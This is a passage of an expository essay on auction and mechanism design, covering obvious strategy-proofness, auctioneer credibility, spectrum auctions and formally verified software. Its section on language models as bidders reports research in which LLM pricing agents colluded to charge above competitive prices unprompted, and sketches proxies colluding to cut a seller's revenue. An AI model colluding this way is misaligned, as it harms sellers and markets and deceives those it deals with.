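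counting only behaviour r that is still possible at that point. The best result of departing from the truthful strategy must be no better than the worst result of sticking to it.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $10 and the clock shows $7. If she quits, she gains $0. If she stays and plans to quit at $10, she gains at least $0, so staying is obviously right. Once the price is above $10, she can gain at most $0 by staying, which she can also get by quitting. In a sealed-bid auction, she might consider bidding $11 instead of $10. At best, the $11 bid wins at a low price, say $6, and she gains $4. At worst, the $10 bid loses and she gains $0. Since $4 is more than $0, the sealed-bid auction fails the test. A $10 bid would also have won at $6, but she has to compare the bids case by case to see this.

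Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Half of the groups played ten sealed-bid second-price auctions and half played ten clock auctions, with prizes worth between $10 and $130. For each auction, Li compared the second-highest bid with the second-highest value. The two would have been equal if everyone had played truthfully.

| Average error | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| First five auctions | $8.04 | $3.19 |
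| Last five auctions | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| First five, with a hidden surcharge | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Last five, with a hidden surcharge | $3.69 | $1.29 |

The errors are large compared with the profit of about $4 that a winner would have made if everyone had bid truthfully. The later auctions added a random surcharge of up to $3 to the price, which made both formats unfamiliar, and bidders still did better in the clock auction. Li also had students divide four small cash prizes. When they submitted ranked lists, 29% of the lists had the prizes in the wrong order. When they instead took turns picking from the remaining prizes, which is obviously strategy-proof, they played correctly significantly more often.

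Obvious strategy-proofness, as Li defines it, may not be the main reason the clock auction reduces misbidding. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) considers an auction in which people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock apply them. Bidders can't act once the clock starts, so the auction is still not obviously strategy-proof, and Li's theory predicts no improvement over ordinary sealed bidding. But the passive clock removes about half of the difference in misbidding between the sealed-bid and clock auctions. The clock in Li's experiment also showed how many rivals remained, which may account for some of the other half. If so, a seller who can't get all the bidders together at once could still get much of the benefit by changing the display.

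The stronger property, obvious strategy-proofness, also rules out many mechanisms. For sales of a single item, Li proved that essentially every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is a form of clock auction in which each bidder faces her own moving price. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2019) corrected a corner case of this theorem. Some other well-known truthful procedures have no obviously strategy-proof version.

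Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each own a house, and each would rather have either of the other houses than keep their own. In the procedure called top trading cycles, everyone points to the house they like best, those who form a cycle trade, and the rest repeat the process. The procedure is truthful, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. An organiser tries to make this obvious by asking questions one at a time, beginning with Ann, who prefers Ben's house to Cat's. If she says so, Ben and Cat may turn out to want each other's houses, and Ann will keep her own, which she likes least. If she lies and points to Cat's house, Cat may want hers, and Ann will get her second choice. Honesty is therefore not obviously best for Ann, because the best result of lying beats the worst result of honesty. Ben or Cat would have the same difficulty if asked first, and Li's proof extends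 this to any group of three or more.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite a similar theorem, by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, for stable matching. The residency match therefore cannot be made obviously truthful as long as the organisers insist on stability. Auctions of many items are easier to make obviously truthful if the designer gives up full efficiency, as the US regulator did when it used a clock auction to buy back television stations' licences.

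### What the operator can hide

Li also proved that an operator can achieve an outcome through an obviously strategy-proof mechanism if and only if she can achieve it while making each participant only promises that the participant could catch her breaking. A sealed second-price auction depends on the auctioneer's promise that the second-highest bid is real, which the winner can't check. If the bids are 15 and 10, the auctioneer can raise the price from 10 to 14 by inventing a bid of 14.

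This temptation is older than Vickrey's theorem. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces second-price stamp sales by post back to 1893 and reports an estimate that several hundred companies held them before 1961. The story about the overcharging Connecticut auctioneer, Jeff Purser, also comes from Lucking-Reiley. Purser excused the overcharging to his wife by saying that a bank loan was due the next day. When she objected, he corrected the invoices and then decided to leave the business. Herbert Trenchard, a veteran collector, told Lucking-Reiley that he sends no postal bids to companies he doesn't trust and bids conservatively in mail sales generally. Still, most postal stamp sales have used the second-price rule since the 1930s. Presumably enough sellers valued their reputations for the format to survive some cheating.

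Akbarpour and Li (the same Li) asked when an operator would follow the rules out of self-interest alone. They call an auction *credible* if the operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no individual bidder would detect. Their trilemma is that no single-item auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue can be sealed-bid, truthful and credible. They assume that bidders have private values drawn independently from the same distribution, that this distribution meets a technical condition called regularity, and that bidders communicate with the auctioneer only in private. The result may not apply to a seller who accepts less revenue or can make her dealings public.

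A first-price auction with the right reserve price gives up truthfulness. The winner pays her own bid, so an invented bid cannot raise her price, but she has to guess how far below her value to bid. The ascending auction with the same reserve gives up sealed bids. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the item is worthless to the seller, and he sets the best reserve, which is 10. The second-to-last bidder quits at 10. The seller could pretend that someone else is still bidding and run the price up to 14, but he doesn't know that the remaining bidder would pay 15. As far as he can tell, there is a 60% chance that she would still be there at 14, so his expected revenue from trying is 8.4, less than the 10 he would collect by stopping.

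The reserve matters here because if he had set none and the second-to-last bidder had quit at 4, continuing to 10 would have raised his expected revenue from 4 to 6.25. Lucking-Reiley notes that auctioneers sometimes invent bidders at live auctions, a practice known as taking bids "off the chandelier", although they have to do it in full view.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) drops the assumption that bidders know what the item is worth to the seller. She can then adjust the reserve price in response to what bids reveal during the sale, while each bidder sees what looks like an ordinary sealed auction, so even the optimal first-price auction is not credible.

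Cryptographers have found a way around the trilemma, and *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises their solution. In an auction designed by Ferreira and Weinberg, each bidder first publishes an encrypted bid and puts down a deposit. Once every bid is in, the bidders reveal them, and anyone who refuses loses the deposit. The auctioneer can still enter a bid under a false name, but she must choose it before seeing the real ones. If her false bid is 14 and the real bids are 15 and 10, she gains 4. If it is 16, she either buys her own item or forfeits a deposit. With large enough deposits, cheating isn't profitable on average.

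This auction is truthful, credible and optimal, and it doesn't contradict the trilemma because it has two rounds and a public record. Ferreira and Weinberg's result requires a secure blockchain that nobody can censor, and a distribution of bidders' values in which very high ones are sufficiently rare. Chitra and colleagues later replaced the blockchain with any channel on which everyone sees every message. An extension covers some sales with several winners, for example when any ten bidders may win, but the protection fails under more complicated rules about who can win together.

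### Google's advertising exchange

The operator's position is especially strong in online advertising, where automated auctions run while a page loads and participants can't observe one another. Google runs a large exchange where publishers sell advertising space on their pages. It also supplies the leading software publishers use to manage that space, and tools advertisers use to bid for it. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had broken the law by monopolising the markets for such exchanges and for publishers' software, and by tying the two products together.

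One practice at issue, Last Look, gave Google's exchange the best price from rival exchanges before it completed its own auction. If the best rival offer was $5, a buyer on Google's exchange could win the ad space by paying slightly more. The rival's buyer might have been willing to pay $6 but had no chance to respond. Google ended the practice when it moved the exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

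The ruling was about competition law and did not find that Google had invented bids. It is relevant to the trilemma because an operator with interests on several sides of a market can gain from information that participants can't see, without breaking any published price rule. Google disputes the ruling and said it would appeal. It argues that publishers have many alternatives and choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective. The court rejected the part of the government's case that concerned the tools for advertisers.

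### Language models as bidders

Language models can now bid on people's behalf. The evidence so far suggests that they are more like human bidders than expected, even though any recent model can state Vickrey's theorem and has no career concerns, which should in principle make the behavioural conditions easy to meet. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) mainly claims that different auction formats rank in the same order with language models as with people. If so, a format that confuses people is also risky for models.

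*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies how an auction's presentation affects language models. Three model bidders receive random values between $0 and $49 and bid in either a sealed second-price auction or a clock auction. Unlike Li's clock auction, this one doesn't reveal when rivals quit, which removes one of the complications in the human experiments. The study also varies the instructions. One version includes an instruction to think through the worst case for each bid. Another describes the payment as a "price to win" that the other bids determine, which comes close to explaining why honest bidding is best. The study's subtitle states its conclusion that simple interfaces steer such agents.

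This kind of repair is much easier with software than with people. The matching organisation has to persuade a new class of medical students every year, while a designer can test an instruction on thousands of simulated auctions and then give it to every bidder. But the designer usually doesn't control all the instructions a bidder receives, and an advertiser who tells her model to be aggressive or to save money may undo the effect.

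A model that bids for someone else also needs an accurate estimate of what the item is worth to that person. David Huang and three colleagues proposed in 2025 that a language model could act as a proxy, asking a bidder about her preferences and reporting them to the auction. This could make it less tedious for her to state values for many packages, which is one of the hardest VCG conditions to meet. But if the proxy misunderstands her preferences, it will report the wrong values even if it reports its estimates honestly.

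Proxies can also bring back the trust problem that the clock was meant to solve. A bidder who watches the price herself never has to disclose her maximum. If she uses a proxy, she has to tell it her maximum in advance, as eBay's customers do when they let the site bid for them, so for her the clock auction becomes a sealed-bid auction. If the operator supplies the proxy, the operator could learn that she would pay 15 before the price has reached 10.

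Collusion is a separate danger. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions, but they used a type of auction in which truthful bidding is not the best policy.

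In a second-price auction, a bidder acting alone has no reason to bid less than the item is worth to her, however similar the models behind the other bids are. But two bidders can gain by acting together. Suppose one company supplies the proxies for the only two bidders, who value the item at 15 and 10. If the second proxy bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing instead of 10, and the two clients can share the savings. The sale is still efficient, because the item goes to the bidder who values it most. But the seller receives nothing, and sees only a high bid and a bid of 0 that looks like a lack of interest.

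## Choosing what to give up: two spectrum auction designs

When a guarantee's conditions cannot all hold, a designer can either accept a weaker guarantee or take on a smaller problem. Telecommunications regulators have tried both on a large scale. Several in Europe let companies bid for packages of licences, and gave up truthfulness to avoid the very low prices that VCG can produce. When the FCC bought licences back from television stations, it reduced each owner's part to little more than a series of yes-or-no answers, which made possible a guarantee even stronger than VCG's.

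### Package bids and prices that losers would not beat

The European sales used the *combinatorial clock auction*, which grew out of a 2006 proposal by Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Milgrom. Milgrom describes the version with the later pricing rule as one of the most widely used formats for selling spectrum. The auction has three main steps.

1. *Clock stage.* The auctioneer posts a price for each category of licence, and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices. The auctioneer raises the price wherever bidders want more than is on sale, and repeats this until demand no longer exceeds supply in any category.
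2. *Final bids.* Each bidder can raise its earlier bids and submit sealed bids for other packages, within limits set by its earlier choices. For example, a company that asked for one licence instead of two when each cost 6 cannot now bid more than 6 extra for the second.
3. *Winners and prices.* The auctioneer considers all the bids from both stages, accepts the compatible set with the highest total, and works out what each winner pays.

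The clock stage helps bidders decide which packages to bid for. The pricing rule deals with the zero-revenue problem by requiring the outcome to be in the core, judged by the bids, which means that no group of bidders has offered the seller more than the winners pay. Many sets of prices may satisfy this requirement. The usual rule is to choose, from the sets with the lowest total, the one closest to the VCG prices.

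In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, bidder 1 offers $2 billion for a pair of licences, while bidders 2 and 3 each offer $2 billion for one licence. Bidders 2 and 3 win and pay nothing. Under the new rule, they must together pay at least the $2 billion that bidder 1 offered. The prices closest to zero that meet this requirement are $1 billion each.

If bidder 2 reports a value of only $0.5 billion, she still wins, because her bid and bidder 3's $2 billion together exceed bidder 1's offer of $2 billion. Her VCG price is still zero, but bidder 3's rises to $1.5 billion, since the others could have had $2 billion of value without him and have only $0.5 billion with him. The VCG prices now total $1.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion less than bidder 1's offer. The rule divides this shortfall equally, so bidder 2 pays $0.25 billion and bidder 3 pays $1.75 billion. By understating her value, bidder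 2 saves $0.75 billion at bidder 3's expense, so the auction is not truthful.

If bidder 2 reports any value b up to 2, she pays b/2, so she wants to bid as little as possible. Bidder 3 is in the same position. If their bids total less than $2 billion, they both lose, and bidder 1 gets licences that were worth twice as much to bidders 2 and 3. Each has to guess the other's bid, much as bidders had to guess in New Zealand.

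No other way of dividing the total would remove this incentive. In *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Abhishek and Hajek (2012) proved that for any rule that keeps prices in the core and any number w of winners, there is a sale in which some winner's price rises at least 1 − 1/w times as fast as her bid. Such sales may be unusual, but they are easy to construct. Suppose a losing bidder offers L for everything and each of w winners bids L/(w − 1) for one item, so any w − 1 of them together match L. The winners' prices must total at least L, so at least one winner pays L/w or more. If she had bid almost nothing, she would still have won and paid almost nothing. Her price therefore rises by at least L/w while her bid rises by L/(w − 1), an average rate of at least 1 − 1/w. With two winners the rate is one half, as in the example. With ten it is nine tenths,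 which is close to a first-price auction, where the price rises exactly as fast as the bid.

Milgrom presents the loss of truthfulness as a deliberate trade-off. Earlier theorists had treated truthfulness as a constraint that a mechanism must satisfy exactly. Robert Day and Milgrom instead required competitive revenue and looked for the prices that minimized the total incentive to misreport. In the example, each winner could save almost $1 billion under these prices by misreporting if the other bid honestly. If winners paid their own bids, which also keeps the outcome in the core, each could save almost $2 billion. Day and Milgrom's rule still gives bidders no strategy that is best whatever the others do.

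### Switzerland, Austria and Britain

Austria's 2013 sale shows how bidders can use the format to raise each other's payments. Three operators competed for 28 blocks of spectrum, and none could win more than half of what was on sale. The clock stage lasted 72 rounds and ended with posted prices totaling just over €2 billion, but under the pricing rule the operators would have paid only about €770 million. The final bids raised that amount, according to *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013), by the regulator, RTR. The operators submitted more than 4,000 final bids, over 65% of them for the largest packages the rules allowed. They bid close to the permitted limits on those packages, but sometimes only 60% to 70% of the limits on smaller ones. Bids for such large packages rarely win, but they raise what the other companies pay. RTR calculated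 that the sale would have raised about €1 billion without those bids.

RTR's *Multiband Auction 800/900/1800 MHz (2013)* lists the final prices, which came to twice that amount.

| Operator | Blocks won | Price (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Telekom | 14 | 1,029.9 |
| T-Mobile | 9 | 654.5 |
| Hutchison | 5 | 330.1 |

The chief executive of A1's parent company called the price "a bitter pill to swallow". The company had been expected to spend €300 million to €500 million, according to Connectivity Business News.

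A smaller sale shows how losing bids can do this. Suppose companies A and B compete for four identical blocks. Each bids 10 for two blocks and 12 for all four, so each wins two. Without B, the auctioneer could have accepted A's bid of 12. With B, A's winning bid is only 10, so B pays the difference of 2. If A raises its bid for all four blocks to 17, B pays 7 instead. A still gets two blocks at the same price, because its price depends on B's bids. A's only risk is winning all four blocks for more than they are worth to it, which could happen only if B bid less than 7 for two. If A saw in the clock stage that B still wanted two blocks when they cost 8, it knows the bid is safe. The limits on final bids offer some protection, but A can loosen them by asking for four blocks for longer than it wants them.

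If B does the same, both companies pay 7 instead of 2. In a presentation on spectrum auctions, Janssen (2018) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. The VCG theorem does not rule out such behaviour, because it assumes that a bidder cares only about her own package and payment. But a telephone company may well benefit when a competitor has less money left to build its network. Janssen adds that the theoretical results favouring the format hold only if bidders have no interest in raising rivals' costs and prices are not adjusted to move them into the core.

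We cannot tell from the Austrian bids alone whether the companies were trying to hurt one another, because a company that really valued half the spectrum highly would also have bid up to its limits. RTR attributed the high price to a "consistently offensive strategy". It noted that it had begun to reveal more information during the clock stage, which gave the bidders a chance to settle on a cheaper division, but they did not do so.

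In Switzerland's 2012 sale, three operators paid just under CHF 1 billion in total. Sunrise paid CHF 482 million, while its larger rival Swisscom paid CHF 360 million for more spectrum. A gap like this can arise without manipulation, because each company's price depends on what the others bid for. Swisscom's rivals may have valued additional spectrum less than Swisscom did. The gap is still difficult for Sunrise's managers to explain to shareholders. Janssen adds that senior executives have to approve bids under rules whose important details they cannot be expected to understand.

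Britain's 2013 sale raised £2.34 billion, less than the £3.5 billion official forecasters had expected. RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) puts the British price for the most sought-after frequencies at €0.51 per megahertz per inhabitant, compared with €0.98 in Austria. Both prices are estimates because the companies paid for whole packages. The same format can therefore produce quite different prices, and the total raised is weak evidence of whether the licences went to the right companies.

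### The case for the format, and what regulators did next

RTR published its defence after two of the three Austrian operators had challenged the result in court and lost. It argued that the auction was meant to give spectrum to the companies that valued it most, and that revenue, high or low, was not a measure of success. This is a fair point about the objective, but nobody outside the companies knows their valuations well enough to say whether the auction achieved it.

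The operators also complained that the risk of winning nothing, if two rivals each took half the spectrum, had forced them to bid too much. RTR replied that any company still active at the end of the clock stage could secure its last package by raising its bid for it, because the rules limited how much rivals could add for extra spectrum. It also pointed out that every winner paid less than it had bid, and concluded that the prices could not have exceeded the licences' value. That conclusion assumes that no company bid more than its package was worth to it, which was the point in dispute, since a company may overbid to avoid being shut out.

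The format looks better when compared with what can happen in simpler auctions. *Bargaining in spectrum auctions* examines Germany's 2015 sale, a relatively transparent auction in which the only bidders were the three existing operators. At the start, they used their bids to look for a division of the spectrum that all three would accept at low prices. RTR had concealed demand from bidders at the start of the Austrian sale to prevent such bargaining. Package bids also remove aggregation risk, so A1 could bid for seven blocks in one band knowing it would not be left with two.

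But experienced bidders can sometimes manage that risk without package bids. Milgrom recounts advising the cable company Comcast in a 2006 US auction. Comcast wanted at least 20 MHz in every major city, or nothing if the total would exceed its budget. In each round, its advisers added up what all the bidders would owe if their current bids won. This sum stops rising when the bidders reach their budgets, so the advisers could forecast the final prices while it was still cheap to withdraw. They concluded that Comcast could afford its package, and Comcast won it.

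Regulators' later choices suggest that many came to prefer simpler rules. Britain used simultaneous ascending auctions for its 2018 and 2021 sales. According to a presentation by Bichler (2018), Austria and Switzerland had proposals by April 2018 for a single-stage clock auction, in which every company pays the same price for the same kind of licence. Bichler lists possible problems with this format too, including unsold licences when companies want several together. Takon reports that, for Austria's 2020 sale, consultants proposed one design based on the simultaneous ascending auction and two with package bids.

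DotEcon (2020) advised the Netherlands to sell three large blocks by sealed bids, with at most one per company, and the remaining spectrum by a clock auction. Package bids at second prices would then decide only which exact frequencies each winner received. At that point each company already knows how much spectrum it has, so it has far fewer options to value and much less to lose from a mistake. In Austria, that step raised €1.5 million out of €2 billion.

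### Buying back television channels

In the 2010s, the FCC had to do more than sell licences, because television stations already held the frequencies that phone companies wanted. A mobile network needs an unbroken block of spectrum, so any station inside the block could have held out for an enormous price. In 2012 Congress therefore guaranteed each station a channel, but not necessarily its existing one. As Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) explain in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, the FCC could then move a station that refused to sell, and make room for it by buying out another station in the area.

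The FCC bought the licences in an auction with falling prices. In its basic form, it worked like this:

1. The FCC offers each station an opening price to go off the air. An owner who declines keeps broadcasting, on whatever channel the FCC assigns.
2. Before lowering a station's price, a program checks whether the station could still fit into the reduced set of channels alongside every station that has declined.
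3. If it fits, the FCC offers a lower price, and the owner accepts or leaves for good. If it does not fit, its price stops falling, and the FCC buys the licence at the last price the owner accepted.

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three stations and only one channel left. The stations are worth 500, 300 and 100 to their owners, and the price starts at 900. When it falls to 500, the owner of the most valuable station leaves the auction and takes the channel. No channel remains for the other two stations, so the FCC buys each for 500.

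An owner of a single station should accept every price above what the station is worth to her and leave when the price falls below that value. The auction is obviously strategy-proof because the worst result of following this rule is at least as good for her as keeping the station, which is at least as good as the best result of departing from the rule.

The design avoids several of the conditions that VCG needs. An owner doesn't have to value packages or work out exactly what her station is worth, because she only has to say whether it is worth more than the current offer. She needs no budget because she is selling. The FCC doesn't need to find the best possible set of stations to buy. If the program checking whether a station fits runs out of time, the FCC treats the station as one that doesn't fit. The FCC may then pay too much or buy a station it didn't need, but the owner's best strategy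 is unchanged.

Checking whether stations fit is NP-hard, like choosing the winners in a package auction. Stations that would interfere with each other cannot share a channel, and some cannot use neighbouring channels. These rules gave more than 2.5 million forbidden combinations for 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada. Newman and colleagues needed a method that would solve the tens of thousands of cases likely to come up, each within about a minute. Many were easy because the new station fitted without moving any of the others. For the rest, the team had a computer search through many possible combinations of existing methods and choose eight to run in parallel. Together, these eight solved 96% of a test set of the harder cases within a minute, compared with 80% for the best existing program.

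The FCC combined this purchase with an ordinary auction that sold the cleared spectrum to phone companies. If the phone companies offered less than the stations would cost, the FCC ran both auctions again with less spectrum to clear. Doraszelski and colleagues report the totals.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Cost of the stations ($ billion) | Phone companies' offers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
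| 1 | 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

The auction ended in March 2017, a year after it began. It cleared 84 MHz, or 14 television channels, and paid $10.1 billion to 175 stations. More than $7 billion went to the Treasury.

### How it compares with VCG

Researchers have to compare the two designs by simulation, because nobody can rerun the real auction with VCG prices. Simulating an auction is easier when it is truthful, because they can assume that each owner bids her station's value. Newman and colleagues could not compute VCG's result for the whole country even in several days, so they studied 218 stations within reach of New York City. They drew 20 sets of station values from a statistical model and ran both auctions on each set. The stations that the falling-price auction took off the air were worth, on average, 4.8% more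 than under VCG. It was therefore slightly less efficient, but its payments were 24% lower.

The lower payments may be due more to the FCC's starting prices than to the auction format. The FCC offered less to stations that had smaller audiences or were easier to fit in. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, used the same 218 stations and found that auctions with these adjusted prices cost 69% as much as auctions with equal starting prices. If that ratio holds here, a falling-price auction with equal starting prices would have cost about as much as VCG, or a little more. The benefit of paying less for small audiences is also uncertain. In a later national study, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues found that it reduced costs under one model of station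 values but slightly raised them under another, built from the actual bids.

The quality of the checking program made a larger and more consistent difference. In the national simulations by Newman and colleagues, a simple checker that never moved stations it had already placed made the auction cost 3.55 times as much. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that even the best existing program would have raised costs by 22% to 45%. The theorem guarantees that honest bidding is best for the owner however bad the program is, so the FCC could not have used it to predict these extra costs.

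Starting with too high a target was also expensive. An owner who left in an early stage could not return, even if the FCC would later have preferred to buy that station. When the simulated auctions included all the real auction's channel types, going through four stages cost 19% to 50% more than starting with the right target. Leyton-Brown and colleagues suggest holding the phone companies' auction first and stopping the purchase as soon as its cost exceeds their offers. This would have saved about a month in the real auction by ending the first stage in its opening round, when the cost had already passed $50 billion.

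Milgrom and three of the other researchers who ran these simulations also helped design the auction or its software, so they had an interest in its success. But they have published their simulator, and several of their findings are unflattering to the FCC's choices.

### Where the stronger guarantee failed

The real auction differed slightly from the one in the theorem, partly by the FCC's choice. A station on the main UHF band could go off the air or accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable VHF channel. The VHF option brought in more potential sellers, and Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimate that the auction might have cost 23% to 32% more without it. But an owner with several options has to decide when to switch between them, so she no longer has an obvious best strategy. Only 13% of bids to move to the upper VHF channels succeeded. The simulations behind the cost estimate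 assume that owners simply chose the best offer in each round, but nobody knows what the best strategy would have been.

The other failure was outside the FCC's design. The theorem assumes that each bidder has one station to sell, and many companies owned several.

In the example with three stations, suppose one company owns those worth 300 and 100. If it bids honestly, it sells both for 500 each and gains 200 + 400 = 600. It could instead withdraw the station worth 300 at the opening price of 900. That station takes the only channel, so the FCC has to buy the other two immediately for 900 each. The company now gains 900 − 100 = 800 and keeps the station worth 300. The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. The outcome is also less efficient, because the station worth 500 goes off the air while the one worth 300 stays on.

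Milgrom also lists a guarantee that no group of bidders in a falling-price auction can depart from honest bidding in a way that makes every member better off. This does not protect against a group whose members share their profits, such as a company that owns several stations. In the example, the owner of the withdrawn station would have gained 200 by selling it, so a separate owner would refuse to withdraw it. A company that owns both stations gives up the 200 because it gains 400 more on the other station.

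Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what withholding might have cost. They valued each eligible station from data such as its cash flow, then compared honest bidding with outcomes in which no owner of several stations could gain by changing its bids. Withholding raised total payments by 13.5% at the final target of 84 MHz and by 42.4% at the initial target of 126 MHz. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as the companies that withheld, because higher prices benefited them too. If withholding raised the actual payments by the lower percentage, it would have added about $1.2 billion.

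These estimates come from a simplified simulation that let owners coordinate their own stations only within a region and assumed that every eligible station took part. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that both simplifications make their estimates of withholding too low. The simulation also predicted much lower payments than the FCC made. There is also some evidence of withholding in actual sales. Private equity firms bought stations before the auction, often several in the same market, then sold 40% of them in it and another 54% soon afterwards. They made a profit on the stations sold in the auction and a loss on those sold later, which fits a plan to hold some stations back but could also mean that they had misjudged which ones the FCC would need.

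Withholding probably doesn't explain why the FCC had to lower its target. Even if withholding had inflated the first stage's $86.4 billion cost by the full 42.4%, honest bids would still have come to about $61 billion, far more than the $23.1 billion the phone companies offered.

A change in the rules could have partly repaired the condition. Withholding is most profitable when a company withdraws a station that would have sold for little and leaves a high-priced one in the auction. Doraszelski and colleagues tested a rule that stops owners of several stations from withdrawing only the ones unlikely to earn much. In their simulations, it removed 71% to 89% of the extra cost. The rule would have required the FCC to treat some owners differently from others, but not to break up any companies.

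### Questions for choosing between the two

- Can participants say what they need to say in the smaller problem? The owner of a local station can do so by accepting or refusing a price. A company building a national network may need to bid for combinations of licences.
- How likely are participants to find the gap in a weaker guarantee? Austria's three operators had professional advice and could each submit thousands of final bids. Hundreds of small sellers with one item each might not notice a similar opportunity, or might find it too small to pursue.
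- Can anyone predict how people will behave? If honest bidding is best for everyone, a designer can simulate the auction before running it. Once it is not, every simulation also depends on a guess about strategy, and the designer should test several.
- Who benefits if the remaining conditions fail? The FCC could have looked up which companies owned more than one station before it opened the bidding. A designer who narrows the problem should look for participants who do not fit the narrower description, especially any who can change it by buying up others.
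- Who bears the cost of a failure? Withheld stations cost taxpayers money. If a badly judged bid leaves a telephone company without spectrum, its customers may have fewer networks to choose from for years, and a refund would not put that right.

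## Applying the checks to formally verified software

Many of the conditions that fail in auctions depend on people, who misjudge values, collude or invent bids. Software is more likely to meet all the conditions of a theorem about it, because a program has no interests and its developers can read every line. One verified operating system kernel has run for more than 15 years without a known functional error in the verified code. When verified systems have failed, the cause has usually been an unproved assumption about something outside the verified code.

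### What a software proof connects

That kernel is called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. If a drone runs its camera and its flight controls on one computer, the kernel has to stop a hacked camera program from interfering with the flight controls.

Developers describe such a system at several levels. The specification states what the kernel may do, programmers write the kernel in the language C, a compiler translates the C into binary machine code, and a processor executes the binary. Let B(X) be the set of behaviours possible at level X. The developers want to establish that

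B(real machine) ⊆ B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Suppose the specification allows no behaviour in which the camera program overwrites the flight controls' memory. Then neither the C code nor the binary allows it, and it cannot happen on the machine.

Engineers can write the specification, the C code and the binary as mathematical objects, so a computer can check a proof that links them. The link between the binary and the real machine has to be assumed, like A in the rule for transferring a guarantee to a real system, because the machine is a physical object with devices attached. These links also don't show that the specification is the one people need. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, warns that formal proofs establish what someone has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

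### What seL4's proofs assume

In 2009 the developers completed a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification states and nothing more. The seL4 project has since proved, for some configurations, that the binary matches the C code, so users of those configurations do not have to trust the compiler. It has also proved security properties, such as that an application cannot change another's data without authorisation.

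seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions in plain language, which few theorems' authors do. They are sorted here by who must make them true, along with one requirement that comes from the security theorems, about write access.

| Condition | Who must make it true |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines in the ARM version) | Kernel developers |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right starting state | Kernel developers |
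| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly | Kernel developers |
| The developers found every condition on how the kernel uses virtual memory | Kernel developers |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Manufacturer, and whoever guards the machine |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | System builder |
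| Components meant to be isolated have no write access to each other | System builder |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Nobody: the developers know it is false |
| The logic is consistent, and the proof checker checked this proof correctly | Logicians and tool builders |

The kernel developers can remove their conditions with further proofs, and they say they have already proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. The system builder's conditions vary between deployments. Disks and network cards often write straight to memory, and a faulty device could overwrite the kernel. A builder can do without such devices, which may make the system slow, or verify their drivers, which costs money. The guarantee can therefore hold for one product and not for another that runs the same verified kernel.

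The condition about leaks is different. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so it does not rule out one program inferring another's secret from how long an operation takes. The developers add that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". If they are right, a guarantee that nothing leaks by any physical means is structurally unreachable, because the model would have to include every effect that anyone could measure. A guarantee that nothing leaks through the channels in the model is reachable, but a buyer who hears only that the kernel keeps secrets could easily mistake it for the broader one.

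### Where the errors turned up

The seL4 project reports no functional errors in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, though it has an interest in that clean record. It has no such interest in the defects it reports from the same period. It found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the code that relied on assumptions about hardware and compilers. It also found defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, such as those for multiple processor cores.

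Outside researchers have found the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested many compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in unverified parts of CompCert. After those were fixed, they found no further cases of CompCert producing wrong code in six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had such errors.

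In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results.

| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
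| Verification tools | 2 |

One system could lose data if it crashed while saving its state. One verification tool would report that a program had passed if the prover crashed. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right without a proof. They then wrote tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Most of the failures were therefore fixable, and ordinary testing would have found them if anyone had known where to test.

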